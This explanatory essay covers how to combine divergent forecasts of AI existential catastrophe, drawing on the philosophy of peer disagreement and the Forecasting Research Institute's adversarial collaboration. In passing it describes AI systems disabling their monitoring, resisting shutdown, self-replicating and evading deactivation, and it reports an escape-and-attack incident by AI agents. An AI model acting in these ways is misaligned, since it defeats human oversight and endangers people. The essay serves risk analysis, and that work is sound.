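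Forecasters can correct for this by publishing two labelled numbers: an independent impression, and an all-things-considered estimate that also accounts for what others believe. Anyone pooling several people's forecasts should use the independent impressions, but someone with only one person's forecast should use the all-things-considered estimate, since it contains more information. In the example, the nine people would each publish 2% as their independent impression and 6% as their all-things-considered estimate. The survey could then report 2.8%, and the nine could still take the researcher's view into account when making decisions.

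A forecaster's independent impression should still allow for their model being wrong. They should base that allowance on their own view of what to expect if the model is wrong, because using a survey would bring other people's opinions back in.

One objection to publishing two numbers is that it can look insincere. If a medical researcher's data suggest that dental floss causes cancer, but the researcher keeps flossing because other scientists are unconvinced, people may conclude that the researcher doesn't believe the data. Publishing both estimates together and explaining why they differ mostly solves this problem. It also protects people with unusual views, who might otherwise move their only published number towards the consensus and leave no record of their disagreement.

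A harder problem is that people can't easily work out what they would think if they had never heard anyone else's number. If someone has known for years that colleagues say 10%, that will have influenced which arguments they take seriously. It is therefore best to record an independent impression before looking at other forecasts. Surveys can help by asking for a probability, showing participants what the others said and then asking again, as long as they publish both sets of answers. The XPT came close to this by having participants forecast alone before they joined teams, but because of the list of earlier estimates, even those first forecasts weren't fully independent.

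## Deciding how far to move from one's own estimate

Someone who has recorded an independent impression and pooled other people's still has to combine the two into an all-things-considered estimate. Suppose their own probability of existential catastrophe from AI is 60%, and the independent impressions of 100 other people pool to 5% for the same event and deadline. The 60% already allows for their model being wrong, so they can't count that doubt again as a reason to move toward 5%. Philosophers who write about disagreement have defended views that would support almost any final estimate between 5% and 60%.

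### One voice among equals

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) implies that they should move nearly all the way to 5%. Lewis argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one epistemic peer. Ferrari and Pedersen's *Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defines peers as people with equal ability, including competence and freedom from bias, and equal knowledge of the relevant evidence and arguments.

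Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other everything they noticed about one tree, but Adam is still 80% sure it is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. Oliver can't see the tree. He knows only these two numbers and that Adam and Beatrice are peers, so he has no reason to favour either and says 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Adam finds the shape of the leaves convincing, but Beatrice has seen the same leaves and isn't convinced, and he has no more reason to think she is missing something than to think he is.

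If both move to 60%, their average Brier score improves by 0.04 whether or not the tree is an oak. If each moves only halfway, to 70% and 50%, they lose a quarter of that gain. Adam would score better by staying at 80% if the tree is an oak, but he can't tell in advance whether it is.

Lewis argues that Adam can set the leaves aside without wasting them, because he has already used them. They are the reason he said 80%, and his 80% makes up half of the average. If he moves to 60% and then back up to 70% because the leaves still look like oak leaves, he has counted his own reasons twice and given himself three-quarters of the weight. Lewis admits that a plain average is only an approximation and can fail badly when people have separate evidence, but Adam and Beatrice have shared theirs.

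With 99 peers, a person's own view gets a hundredth of the weight, or even less if the others are much better informed. Lewis compares that second case to someone with a sundial standing next to an atomic clock, who would not average the two readings.

Most people who refuse to move that far think they have a special reason. Lewis tests this by asking, "How are you better?" When 38 American economists answered a poll, they were fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. They all know the textbook argument against minimum wages, so they probably know something else as well, and someone who has just learned that argument shouldn't assume it settles the matter. Similarly, someone who reaches 60% because almost any goal would give an AI a reason to seek power should remember that Carlsmith, Garfinkel and Thorstad all knew that argument,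 and that their original estimates were 5% or lower.

Finding a fault in the experts isn't enough to pass the test. Suppose the person at 60% dismisses the superforecasters because they underestimated AI progress. That is a good reason only if the person did better on the same questions. Even then, the superforecasters might have better judgement overall. And dropping them from the pool leaves other informed people, such as the AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey, whose median was 10%, far below 60%.

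### Equal weight, independence and the evidence itself

The Princeton philosopher Adam Elga defends much the same position for a single peer in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), where he calls it the equal-weight view. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. They start out thinking that they are equally good judges. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them may reasonably be 70% confident of having been right. After 100 disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that the other was the worse judge. But the friends have learned only that they often disagree, which isn't evidence about who made the mistakes.

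Giving someone else's opinion equal weight can still mean moving less than halfway toward it. Elga's rule is to ask how likely we would have thought ourselves to be right before working through the question, given what we later learn about the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The friend who got $28 can reasonably keep that answer, because people who find an answer absurd are usually right that it is wrong. That advantage disappears if the other friend finds $28 equally absurd and each has been wrong in about half of their past disputes of this kind. Disputes about AI often resemble this symmetrical case, since people who put the risk at 60% and people who put it at 0.1% may find each other's estimates ridiculous.

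Elga's rule depends on judging the other person without relying on the reasoning in dispute. The philosopher David Christensen states this as a general requirement, which Ferrari and Pedersen call the Independence Principle. Without something like it, anyone could dismiss a critic by arguing that the critic's wrong conclusion shows poor judgment.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal-weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One correctly says 20%, and the other misjudges it and says 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, although only one made a mistake. Kelly also imagines evidence that supports 30% and two peers who misread it as supporting 70% and 90%. The equal-weight view implies that 80% is reasonable for both to believe once they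 average their estimates, but it seems implausible that averaging two misreadings is enough to make a belief reasonable.

Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, holds that what people should believe depends on all their evidence, including both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. Ferrari and Pedersen illustrate this with a mathematician who correctly proves a famous conjecture but finds that the whole profession rejects the proof. On Kelly's view, she should become less confident, but she may remain fairly confident because her proof is correct.

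Kelly seems right that evidence still matters when people disagree about it. An experiment bears on the answer even if everyone in a pool has overlooked it. But his view gives little help to someone deciding how far to move from their own estimate of 60%, because a person who has misread the evidence feels just as sure as one who has read it correctly. Nobody can yet check an argument about superintelligence line by line, as others can eventually check a mathematical proof, so a person who relies on having read the evidence correctly needs some sign that they have, besides their own confidence.

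### Who counts as a peer on AI?

Elga accepts that the equal-weight view would be absurd if it required us to suspend judgement on everything that intelligent people dispute. He thinks it doesn't, because we rarely count our opponents as peers on such questions. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it, because she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions. The equal-weight view therefore doesn't require Ann to move towards Beth's position.

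AI risk is connected to other disputes in the same way. Someone who puts the risk at 60% and someone who puts it at 0.1% probably also disagree about how soon AI will surpass people, whether training gives AI systems the goals their developers want, and whether companies would notice deception in time. If each treats these disagreements as a reason to ignore the other's estimate, the person at 60% will average with people at 50% and 70%, and will hardly move. Elga's answer makes equal weight easier to accept, but on this question it also leaves equal weight with little effect on people's estimates. A fairer method is to judge people on related questions only where the answers are now known, such as how quickly AI systems improved. That excludes far fewer people, and neither side can use its own disputed views to judge the other.

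There is still a good case for considering people's reasoning about AI when choosing peers. Suppose we choose two people as peers for their training and general record, then ask them to explain their forecasts. One says that extinction is impossible because an AI system can only follow rules that programmers have written into it. If we had known about this misunderstanding beforehand, we would have trusted that person less on AI. It would be strange to ignore it merely because it came up in an explanation of the forecast. Developers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour as a list of rules, so we would have a good reason to give this person less weight whatever we thought about extinction.

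A protectionist, for example, could abuse this permission to dismiss every economist who supports free trade. It seems safe only for mistakes that informed people on both sides would recognise, and only if we look equally hard for mistakes among people who agree with us. Someone who says 90% because they believe companies never test their models before release should get less weight too. These exclusions will remove some careless answers, but they won't raise a pooled estimate of 5% to nearly 60%, because many people with low estimates understand the subject well.

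### Is there an expert class?

Lewis's rule is to find the people most likely to know, believe what they agree on, and have little confidence in any answer if they disagree. He acknowledges that these people can be hard to identify. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have denied that anyone could soon make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. The physicists were the relevant experts, but recognizing that required some knowledge of how the new bomb would work.

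No single group has all the expertise needed to forecast AI catastrophe, and safety specialists may have entered their field because they were already worried. Lewis faces a similar problem with philosophers of religion. Most of them believe in God, although most other philosophers don't. He gives their opinion less weight because believers are more likely to choose that specialty, and puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. Reaching that figure requires a good deal of judgement about whose opinions should count and why. He admits that modesty begins to look like an inside view once it needs so many such judgements.

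One of his modifications, which suits AI well, is to use our own model to decide which questions matter and take the answers from the people who know most about each one. In Lewis's example of space travel, astronomers and rocket scientists agreed about the acceleration a rocket would need, but only the rocket scientists knew whether anyone could produce it. Suppose the person at 60% gives a 90% chance that somebody builds very powerful AI, an 80% chance that it then seeks power, and an 83% chance that people then fail to contain it. If that person has studied AI training for years but knows little about security or government, they might keep the first two figures and ask specialists for the last. If the specialists say 20%, the total drops to 14%. The person then defers to others far more than if they had stayed at 60%, but keeps the part of the model they have most reason to trust.

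### When the others lack some evidence

Adam and Beatrice had shared all their evidence, but people who forecast AI catastrophe sometimes have evidence that others lack. Elga deals with this by separating an adviser's judgement from her information. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 5% chance of rain, but doesn't know that I have been seeding the clouds. If I trust her judgement, I should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her.

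Lewis gives the same advice about private evidence. A researcher who has watched an unreleased AI system disable its monitoring should ask what the other forecasters would estimate if they knew. Suppose the researcher thinks this observation is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The pool's 5% then becomes 17%. But people tend to overrate evidence they found themselves. If the other forecasters would give it a likelihood ratio of only 2, the result is 9.5%. Both figures are well below 60%. The researcher should use the ratio that informed colleagues would accept, unless there is good reason to think they would misjudge it.

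This also answers part of the complaint that modesty makes people slow to respond to new evidence. A modest person can estimate how the people surveyed would answer today, rather than waiting for the next survey.

### Does modesty defeat itself?

The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal-weight view is itself a philosophical position, and many able philosophers reject it. Lewis concedes that only a minority of philosophers hold views like his. Someone who defers to experts about everything should therefore apparently defer to them about the equal-weight view as well, which would mean they should stop deferring.

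*Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen, 2013) gives the example of Connie, who is 99% sure that people should give way to their peers. Steadman, whom she regards as a peer, is just as sure that they should stand firm. Connie gives way and drops to about 50%. But she now thinks there is an even chance that she should have stood firm at 99%, so she splits the difference and moves up to about 75%. She now favors giving way again, so she comes down to about 62%. Her confidence eventually settles at about two-thirds.

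If the same mixing is right for AI, doubt about modesty has a large effect. Lewis's rule gives 5.5% with a linear pool, so someone with two-thirds confidence in that rule and one-third in keeping their own 60% would arrive at about 24%. However, Christensen is suspicious of mixing rules this way, because the more Connie favours giving way, the less confident it makes her that giving way is correct. Lewis adds that most of his philosophical opponents seem to defend the right to stand firm, which is different from claiming that people who do so are more accurate. Someone who wants an accurate probability of catastrophe therefore has less reason to put a third of the weight on standing firm.

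Some philosophers do treat the objection as decisive. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concluded that the general view "stands refuted" and proposed giving way on most matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. Christensen finds this exemption hard to accept, because reasoning about disagreement is as fallible as reasoning elsewhere in philosophy. He also shows that the objection would count against rules that seem clearly right. Suppose someone thinks about a complex issue for ten minutes, then learns that many cleverer people have studied it for years and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. Surely that person should become less confident, yet a rule requiring this could, in some circumstances, undermine itself in the same way.

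Christensen accepts that good principles of reasoning sometimes conflict. Lewis exempts modesty from its own scope and admits that this is inelegant. Neither answer is entirely satisfying, but the puzzle gives a forecaster little reason to ignore other people. A doctor who learns that she is severely sleep-deprived, and that many rested colleagues disagree with her diagnosis, should doubt it even if nobody has found a self-consistent general rule that explains why.

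### The case for trusting oneself over experts

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) makes a more practical case against modesty. He agrees that an amateur shouldn't expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who finds a wrong price can make money by correcting it. But in many other areas, decision-makers gain nothing by being right, and outsiders who spot a mistake can't profit from it. He thinks a careful outsider can often recognise these areas and do better there than the official experts. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money. Another is his wife's winter depression, which he treated with far more lamps than standard light therapy uses.

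Forecasting AI catastrophe fits Yudkowsky's description of a field that doesn't correct its errors. Nobody can be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, and a researcher who gives an unusual estimate risks looking foolish long before events could prove it right. This is a reason to trust the pooled 5% less than we would trust a market price. But a dissenter who estimates 60% isn't rewarded for accuracy either, and their friends may admire them for being worried. Weak incentives can explain why the consensus might be wrong, but they don't show that its estimate is too low.

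Lewis makes a similar reply about experts in general, arguing that bad incentives rarely make a field worse than useless. Drug companies want favourable results whether or not a drug works, but such results are easier to get when it does. An outsider without the companies' bias may still know much less than they do. Lewis also says that the best-known contrarians are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. He compares them to venture capitalists, who can do well overall although most of their investments fail. Yudkowsky's early concern about AI was a very good call and should raise other people's estimates, but it doesn't follow that they should adopt his.

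Lewis offers no systematic count of contrarians' successes and failures, so his claim is also an impression, and Yudkowsky's two examples are even weaker evidence of a track record. Both men may be right about different questions. A careful amateur can sometimes find an overlooked treatment that is easy to test, and learn within weeks whether it works. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be tested this way, so people who trust their own judgement about it can't find out if that trust was misplaced.

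### From 60% and 5% to one number

The table shows what the person at 60% should believe for each weight they might put on their own estimate. The remaining weight goes on the pool's 5%.

| Weight on own estimate | Log-odds pool | Linear pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 101 | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| 25% | 10.8% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 21.9% | 32.5% |

The top row shows Lewis's rule applied to 101 peers. The choice of pooling rule hardly matters there because the person's own estimate of 60% gets so little weight, but it matters a great deal when they keep a quarter of the weight on that estimate. If the weight is meant as the chance that their own model is the right one, the linear pool is the right rule, and it gives 18.8%.

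A simple calculation shows when a quarter might be justified. Let v be the variance of one person's error, and let the pool be worth m independent people, so that its error has variance v/m. Suppose the dissenter is as accurate as any other individual, and that their error is independent of the pool's. If they put weight w on their own estimate, the variance of the combined error is

w²v + (1−w)²v/m,

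which is smallest when w = 1/(m+1). If the 100 people in the pool have independent errors, m is 100 and the dissenter should get 1/101 of the weight, as Lewis recommends. But if the errors of any two people in the pool have a correlation of 0.3, the pool is worth only about 3.3 independent people, and the dissenter should get about 23%. A quarter of the weight therefore doesn't require any claim to be cleverer than the others. It requires having reached one's view separately from a group whose members share many of their errors.

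Few people can honestly say that about AI risk, even if their conclusion is unusual, because most have learned from the same sources as the rest of the pool. If the dissenter's error is as strongly correlated with the other members' errors as those are with one another, the right weight is again 1 in 101. To deserve a weight of a quarter despite that correlation, the dissenter would have to answer Lewis's question about how one is better by showing that their typical error is about 30% smaller than the average member's.

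A record of successful disagreement could justify such a claim. Suppose someone disagreed with the consensus on ten comparable questions and was right about three of them. Lewis would consider that a good record for a contrarian. If they put the chance that they are right this time at 30%, the linear pool gives 21.5%. But comparable questions are hard to find, since forecasts of AI progress don't test anyone's judgement about whether people could contain a dangerous system.

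One should also give more weight to one's own estimate if it rests on evidence that the others lack, as long as that evidence would change their minds if they saw it. The best way to find out is to show them. Suppose a researcher expects an unpublished argument to move readers from 5% to 30%, but they move only to 7%. The researcher expected the argument to multiply the readers' odds by about eight, but it multiplied them by only about 1.4. Unless the readers misunderstood it, the researcher should now consider the argument weaker. Lewis mentions a version of this test that is harder to evade, in which the dissenter and a sceptic hire an expert to read the argument. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert moves substantially towards the dissenter's view, and otherwise the dissenter pays.

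A person at 60% who has no relevant record, unshared evidence or converts should end up much closer to 5% than to 60%. Moving all the way to 5.2% would be trusting the pool too much, since nobody knows how accurate its members are on this question or how many separate opinions it contains. For someone who has studied the subject carefully but has no special advantage, giving their own estimate a weight of 10% seems a reasonable starting point, and the result is roughly 7% to 10%. The 10% weight is a judgement, and anyone who uses it should say so.

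### Which model to believe and which to research

If everyone deferred to the consensus, nobody would have a reason to build new models, and the consensus would never improve. This objection to deference is serious for AI risk because the existing models are few and new, and the field can't count on experience to correct them. Lewis agrees that a community of purely modest people would stagnate, but he answers that people can develop and argue for a model without believing it is probably right. The person whose own estimate is 60% can publish that number as their independent impression, spend years on the model behind it, and use about 10% when deciding how to vote or what to advise a government.

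The economist Scott Sumner says he argues for his own theory because he thinks the profession makes progress when people reach their conclusions independently. But he says that if he were dictator, he should carry out the policy that most economists favour, since he sees no objective reason to prefer his view to that of a rival such as Paul Krugman.

Lewis concedes that some people may not be able to work this way, because they need to be overconfident to spend a career on an unpopular idea. He also complains that the communities most concerned with AI risk praise independent thinking but defer heavily to a few admired figures. If he is right, these communities are losing new models of the risk without gaining the accuracy that comes from pooling many people's estimates.

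A model can be worth researching even if it is probably wrong. Suppose ten researchers each develop a different model of AI risk, each model has a 5% chance of being correct, and at most one can be correct. Each researcher should expect to be wrong, but there is a 50% chance that one of them is right. If all ten worked on the most popular model instead, that chance would be 5%.

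## Working on disagreements that survive discussion

Suppose 11 people put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and 11 others put it at 0.12%. Their mean is 10%, which nobody on the panel believes. The mean also depends on whom the organisers invited. With five worried people and 17 unworried ones, it would have been 4.6%. Someone who sees only the 10% will imagine a moderately worried panel and won't learn that it is split into two groups with incompatible expectations about AI.

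It is worth trying to understand why the groups still disagree before averaging their forecasts. They may have different events in mind, or may not have understood each other's arguments. If neither is true, they can still look for future events that would change their minds.

### Months of debate in the XPT

The XPT's experts and superforecasters debated for months, but neither group persuaded the other much. They ended with the eightfold gap on extinction from AI, but were closer on some short-range questions. The experts expected an AI system to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035.

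Critics offered several explanations. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Damien Laird, a participant, thought his team's discussions had dwindled as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, another participant, noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise. He also admitted he had been unprepared to argue that AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed. If these critics were right, more time and better advocates should have brought the groups together.

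### Eight weeks with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

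The institute recruited 11 "skeptics" from the XPT, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. It also recruited 11 "concerned" people whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's views. The skeptics also read essays on AI risk and could question specialists from organisations including DeepMind.

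The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Much of this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their estimates on reflection and four lowered them. At the end, the skeptics' highest estimate was 2% and the concerned group's lowest was 2.4%, so the groups still didn't overlap.

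Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the disagreement persisted. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. Both could explain, for example, that skeptics think killing everyone is very hard, and that concerned people expect AI systems with many different goals to seek resources and resist shutdown. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics hadn't mentioned the argument that survival requires many things to go right, though Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who made it.

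Another reader argued that an argument that doesn't persuade careful people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to justify a high estimate. A participant replied that the institute had chosen these superforecasters because their estimates were low, and that several concerned participants had equally good records. The participant is right that the study can't show how a typical superforecaster would respond to the arguments. But the study does show that intelligent people can spend weeks on them, learn to explain them, and remain unconvinced.

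The definition of the event doesn't explain most of the gap either. The study counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million people, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for a million years. One reader estimated that this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI seizing power, because AI systems might take control permanently but leave many people alive. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%. That ratio is much smaller than for the original question, but still very large. Neither question measures how far the groups disagree about a takeover without mass deaths.

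### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. They needed a way to compare these cruxes, because an event that would completely change someone's mind is of little use if it almost certainly won't happen.

In an illustrative case of scoring a crux, a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25%, gives the crux a 30% chance of occurring, and would move to 40% if it did. The current estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, so the forecaster's estimate if the crux doesn't occur must be (0.25 − 0.30 × 0.40) / 0.70, or 18.6%. A skeptic's estimate if the crux doesn't occur can be calculated the same way.

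| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk now | 25% | 0.12% |
| Chance that the crux occurs | 30% | 10% |
| Risk if it occurs | 40% | 0.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 18.6% | 0.08% |

Rosenberg and colleagues score a crux by its value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve their log score. Someone whose estimate is p expects a log score of

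−p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p),

which is 0.562 at 25%. After learning the answer, the concerned forecaster would expect 0.673 at 40% or 0.480 at 18.6%, for a weighted average of 0.538. The crux therefore improves the expected score by 0.024. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would improve it by the full 0.562, so the crux is worth 4.4% of an oracle. The skeptic's expected score improves by only 0.0004, but it was only 0.0093 to begin with, so for the skeptic too the crux is worth 4.4% of an oracle.

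The crux is equally informative to both by this measure, yet they would remain far apart whether or not it occurs. The skeptic's risk estimate would be 0.5% if it occurs and 0.08% if it doesn't, while the other's would be 40% or 18.6%. If the skeptic accepted the other's 30% chance of the crux and changed nothing else, the skeptic's overall risk estimate would rise only to 0.20%. If the skeptic kept the 10% chance but accepted the other's view of how dangerous each outcome would be, it would rise to 20.7%. Nearly all of their disagreement is about how dangerous each outcome would be, so arguing about whether the crux will occur is mostly a waste of their time.

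A separate score measures how much a crux should reduce the gap between two people. The gap here is 24.9 percentage points. It would grow to 39.5 if the crux occurred and shrink to 18.5 if it didn't. Pooling the two forecasters' log-odds gives the crux a 17.9% chance, so the expected gap is 22.3 points, about a tenth smaller than now. (The study scored the gap on a logarithmic scale, but this simpler version shows the idea.)

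### The cruxes they found

The table gives each group's median answers for some of the study's cruxes, all with deadlines around 2030. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Crux | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it occurs | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
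| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The computing needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 32% | 2% | 0.3% |
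| AI decides or heavily influences an election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |

The most informative crux for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. Most skeptics said they wouldn't change their own forecasts at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. Participants may just be deferring to people like themselves, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they expect people they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. Such a crux doesn't help anyone discover what those reasons would be.

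Several popular topics were almost useless as cruxes. The median participant in both groups would not change their estimate of the risk after learning whether the American economy had grown by 4% a year, or whether the government had begun requiring AI systems to be tested before release. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's data, a participant called Eve gives a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people. Her estimate of the risk is 3% whether or not the attack happens, so the question has no value to her as a crux.

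The METR question was expected to narrow the gap between the groups the most, and it was the best crux for about 40% of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. In a typical pair, Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would reduce their gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. (Weighting the published figures directly gives 21.7.) The expected reduction comes from the more likely case, in which METR finds nothing and Yael drops to 19.4%. A positive finding would widen the gap in percentage points, because Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%.

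Better questions might achieve more, but the skeptics' low estimates limit how far anyone can expect the skeptics to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or above, because those cases alone would raise their current estimate above 0.1%.

Most of the cruxes won't be resolved until their deadlines around 2030 unless the events in question happen first. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is relevant to the METR question but doesn't settle it. An evaluator would have to conclude that AI systems can replicate, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a test, and an escape followed by an attack doesn't establish all three.

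### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. They also gave similar chances to at least one very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

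| Period in which a very bad outcome occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these | 60% | 70% |

The skeptics expected much of the danger to come after 2100. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

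The longer period explains only part of the agreement. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics', but for the wider set of bad outcomes by the same date it was less than five times as high. Including less extreme outcomes therefore reduced the ratio more than adding nine centuries did.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups reason differently. Skeptics started from the assumption that the world changes slowly and wanted demonstrations of danger. Concerned participants started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, and trusted arguments with several steps. One reader asked whether the concerned participants trust such arguments on every subject or only on AI, where the conclusion suits them. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it at length, so the difference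 may come from the position they are defending. Comparing how the same people reason about other unprecedented events would help settle this.

### Conditional trees

A conditional tree shows how a forecaster would respond if several cruxes occurred together, which Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask their participants. To build one, the forecaster starts with the most informative question, then chooses the next question separately for each answer. The Forecasting Research Institute has built trees of this kind from AI experts' forecasts.

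Suppose the crux in the illustrative case is whether an evaluator finds that an AI system can copy itself and evade shutdown. If the evaluator does find this, the concerned forecaster may next want to know whether governments will halt the training of more capable systems. If not, it may be more useful to ask whether AI will take over most AI research anyway. The tree could then look like this, with made-up numbers.

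| Evaluator finds the ability? | Next question | Chance of reaching this point | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Governments halt training | 7.5% | 16% |
| Yes | Governments don't | 22.5% | 48% |
| No | AI takes over most AI research | 14% | 33% |
| No | AI doesn't | 56% | 15% |

The weighted average of the risks is still 25%, but the possible estimates now range from 15% to 48%. If a skeptic fills in the same tree, the two forecasters can find the branch where their answers differ most. They might agree about the evaluator and the research but disagree about whether governments would act, which is a narrower question with its own experts. LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress are a simple version of such a tree, with one split.

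Trees quickly become impractical, because ten successive yes-or-no questions lead to 1,024 end points. Forecasters also have to imagine unlikely combinations of events, and their answers about these may be little better than guesses. Two or three levels are probably enough to show where a disagreement lies.

### Disputes about facts, causes and values

New evidence can't settle a disagreement about values, so it helps to know what kind of disagreement one has. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with AI researchers. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and judgments of what is desirable. The paper's original version, from December 2025, had no separate category for forecasts.

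For existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments, and judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. They then looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. On average, 40% of the roots were causal, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about current facts and 11% were about values. Current facts made up 39% of the premises, so people disagreed about them much less than their frequency would suggest.

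One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defensive AI systems countering harmful ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks humanity won't get a second chance after a failure. Both consider extinction unacceptable, so more argument about that would be pointless, but evidence about how suddenly abilities emerge could help resolve their disagreement.

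Koçak and colleagues' percentages are rough. The speakers weren't answering one another, and the study used language models to identify which statements conflicted and which of those conflicts were root disagreements. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content, but extracting an argument is easier than diagnosing a disagreement. Speakers also leave many of their values unstated, so the models had to infer them.

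The adversarial collaboration has been cited as independent support for the view that the dispute is mainly about causes and forecasts. It supports that view less than it seems to, because its main question was how likely a defined event was, not how bad it would be. Values matter more when forecasters have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. For example, Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his premises disagreed widely about whether a permanent loss of human power would count as one, and no experiment on AI systems would settle that. The two sides should forecast the loss of power itself, then state separately how bad they think it would be.

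Causal disputes can be hard to settle too. Researchers can test whether a particular training method makes current AI systems deceptive, but not whether humanity could recover from losing a conflict with a superintelligence.

### When to report two estimates

More discussion will probably achieve little once both sides agree on what event they are forecasting, can state each other's arguments in terms the other accepts, and have found that their main cruxes won't be settled before someone has to decide. If another round of debate then changes nobody's mind, any agreement reached by pressing further will mostly reflect who tired first. It is better to publish both estimates, with the number of people behind each, how the organisers recruited them, and what each group expects to see next. For this study, that means reporting 20% and 0.12%, and explaining that the organisers chose to have equal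 numbers of people in each group, so the group sizes don't show how common either view is.

A decision-maker may not need to choose between the two groups' estimates. Many of the skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If a safety measure is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.05%, both groups' estimates justify it. If it is worthwhile only above 5%, only the concerned group's estimate justifies it, and the decision depends on how much weight each group deserves. With a linear pool, the measure is then worthwhile if the concerned group's estimate gets a weight of at least 25%. Someone who can't settle on an exact weight may still be sure whether it is above or below 25%.

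## Testing calibration and reporting the estimate

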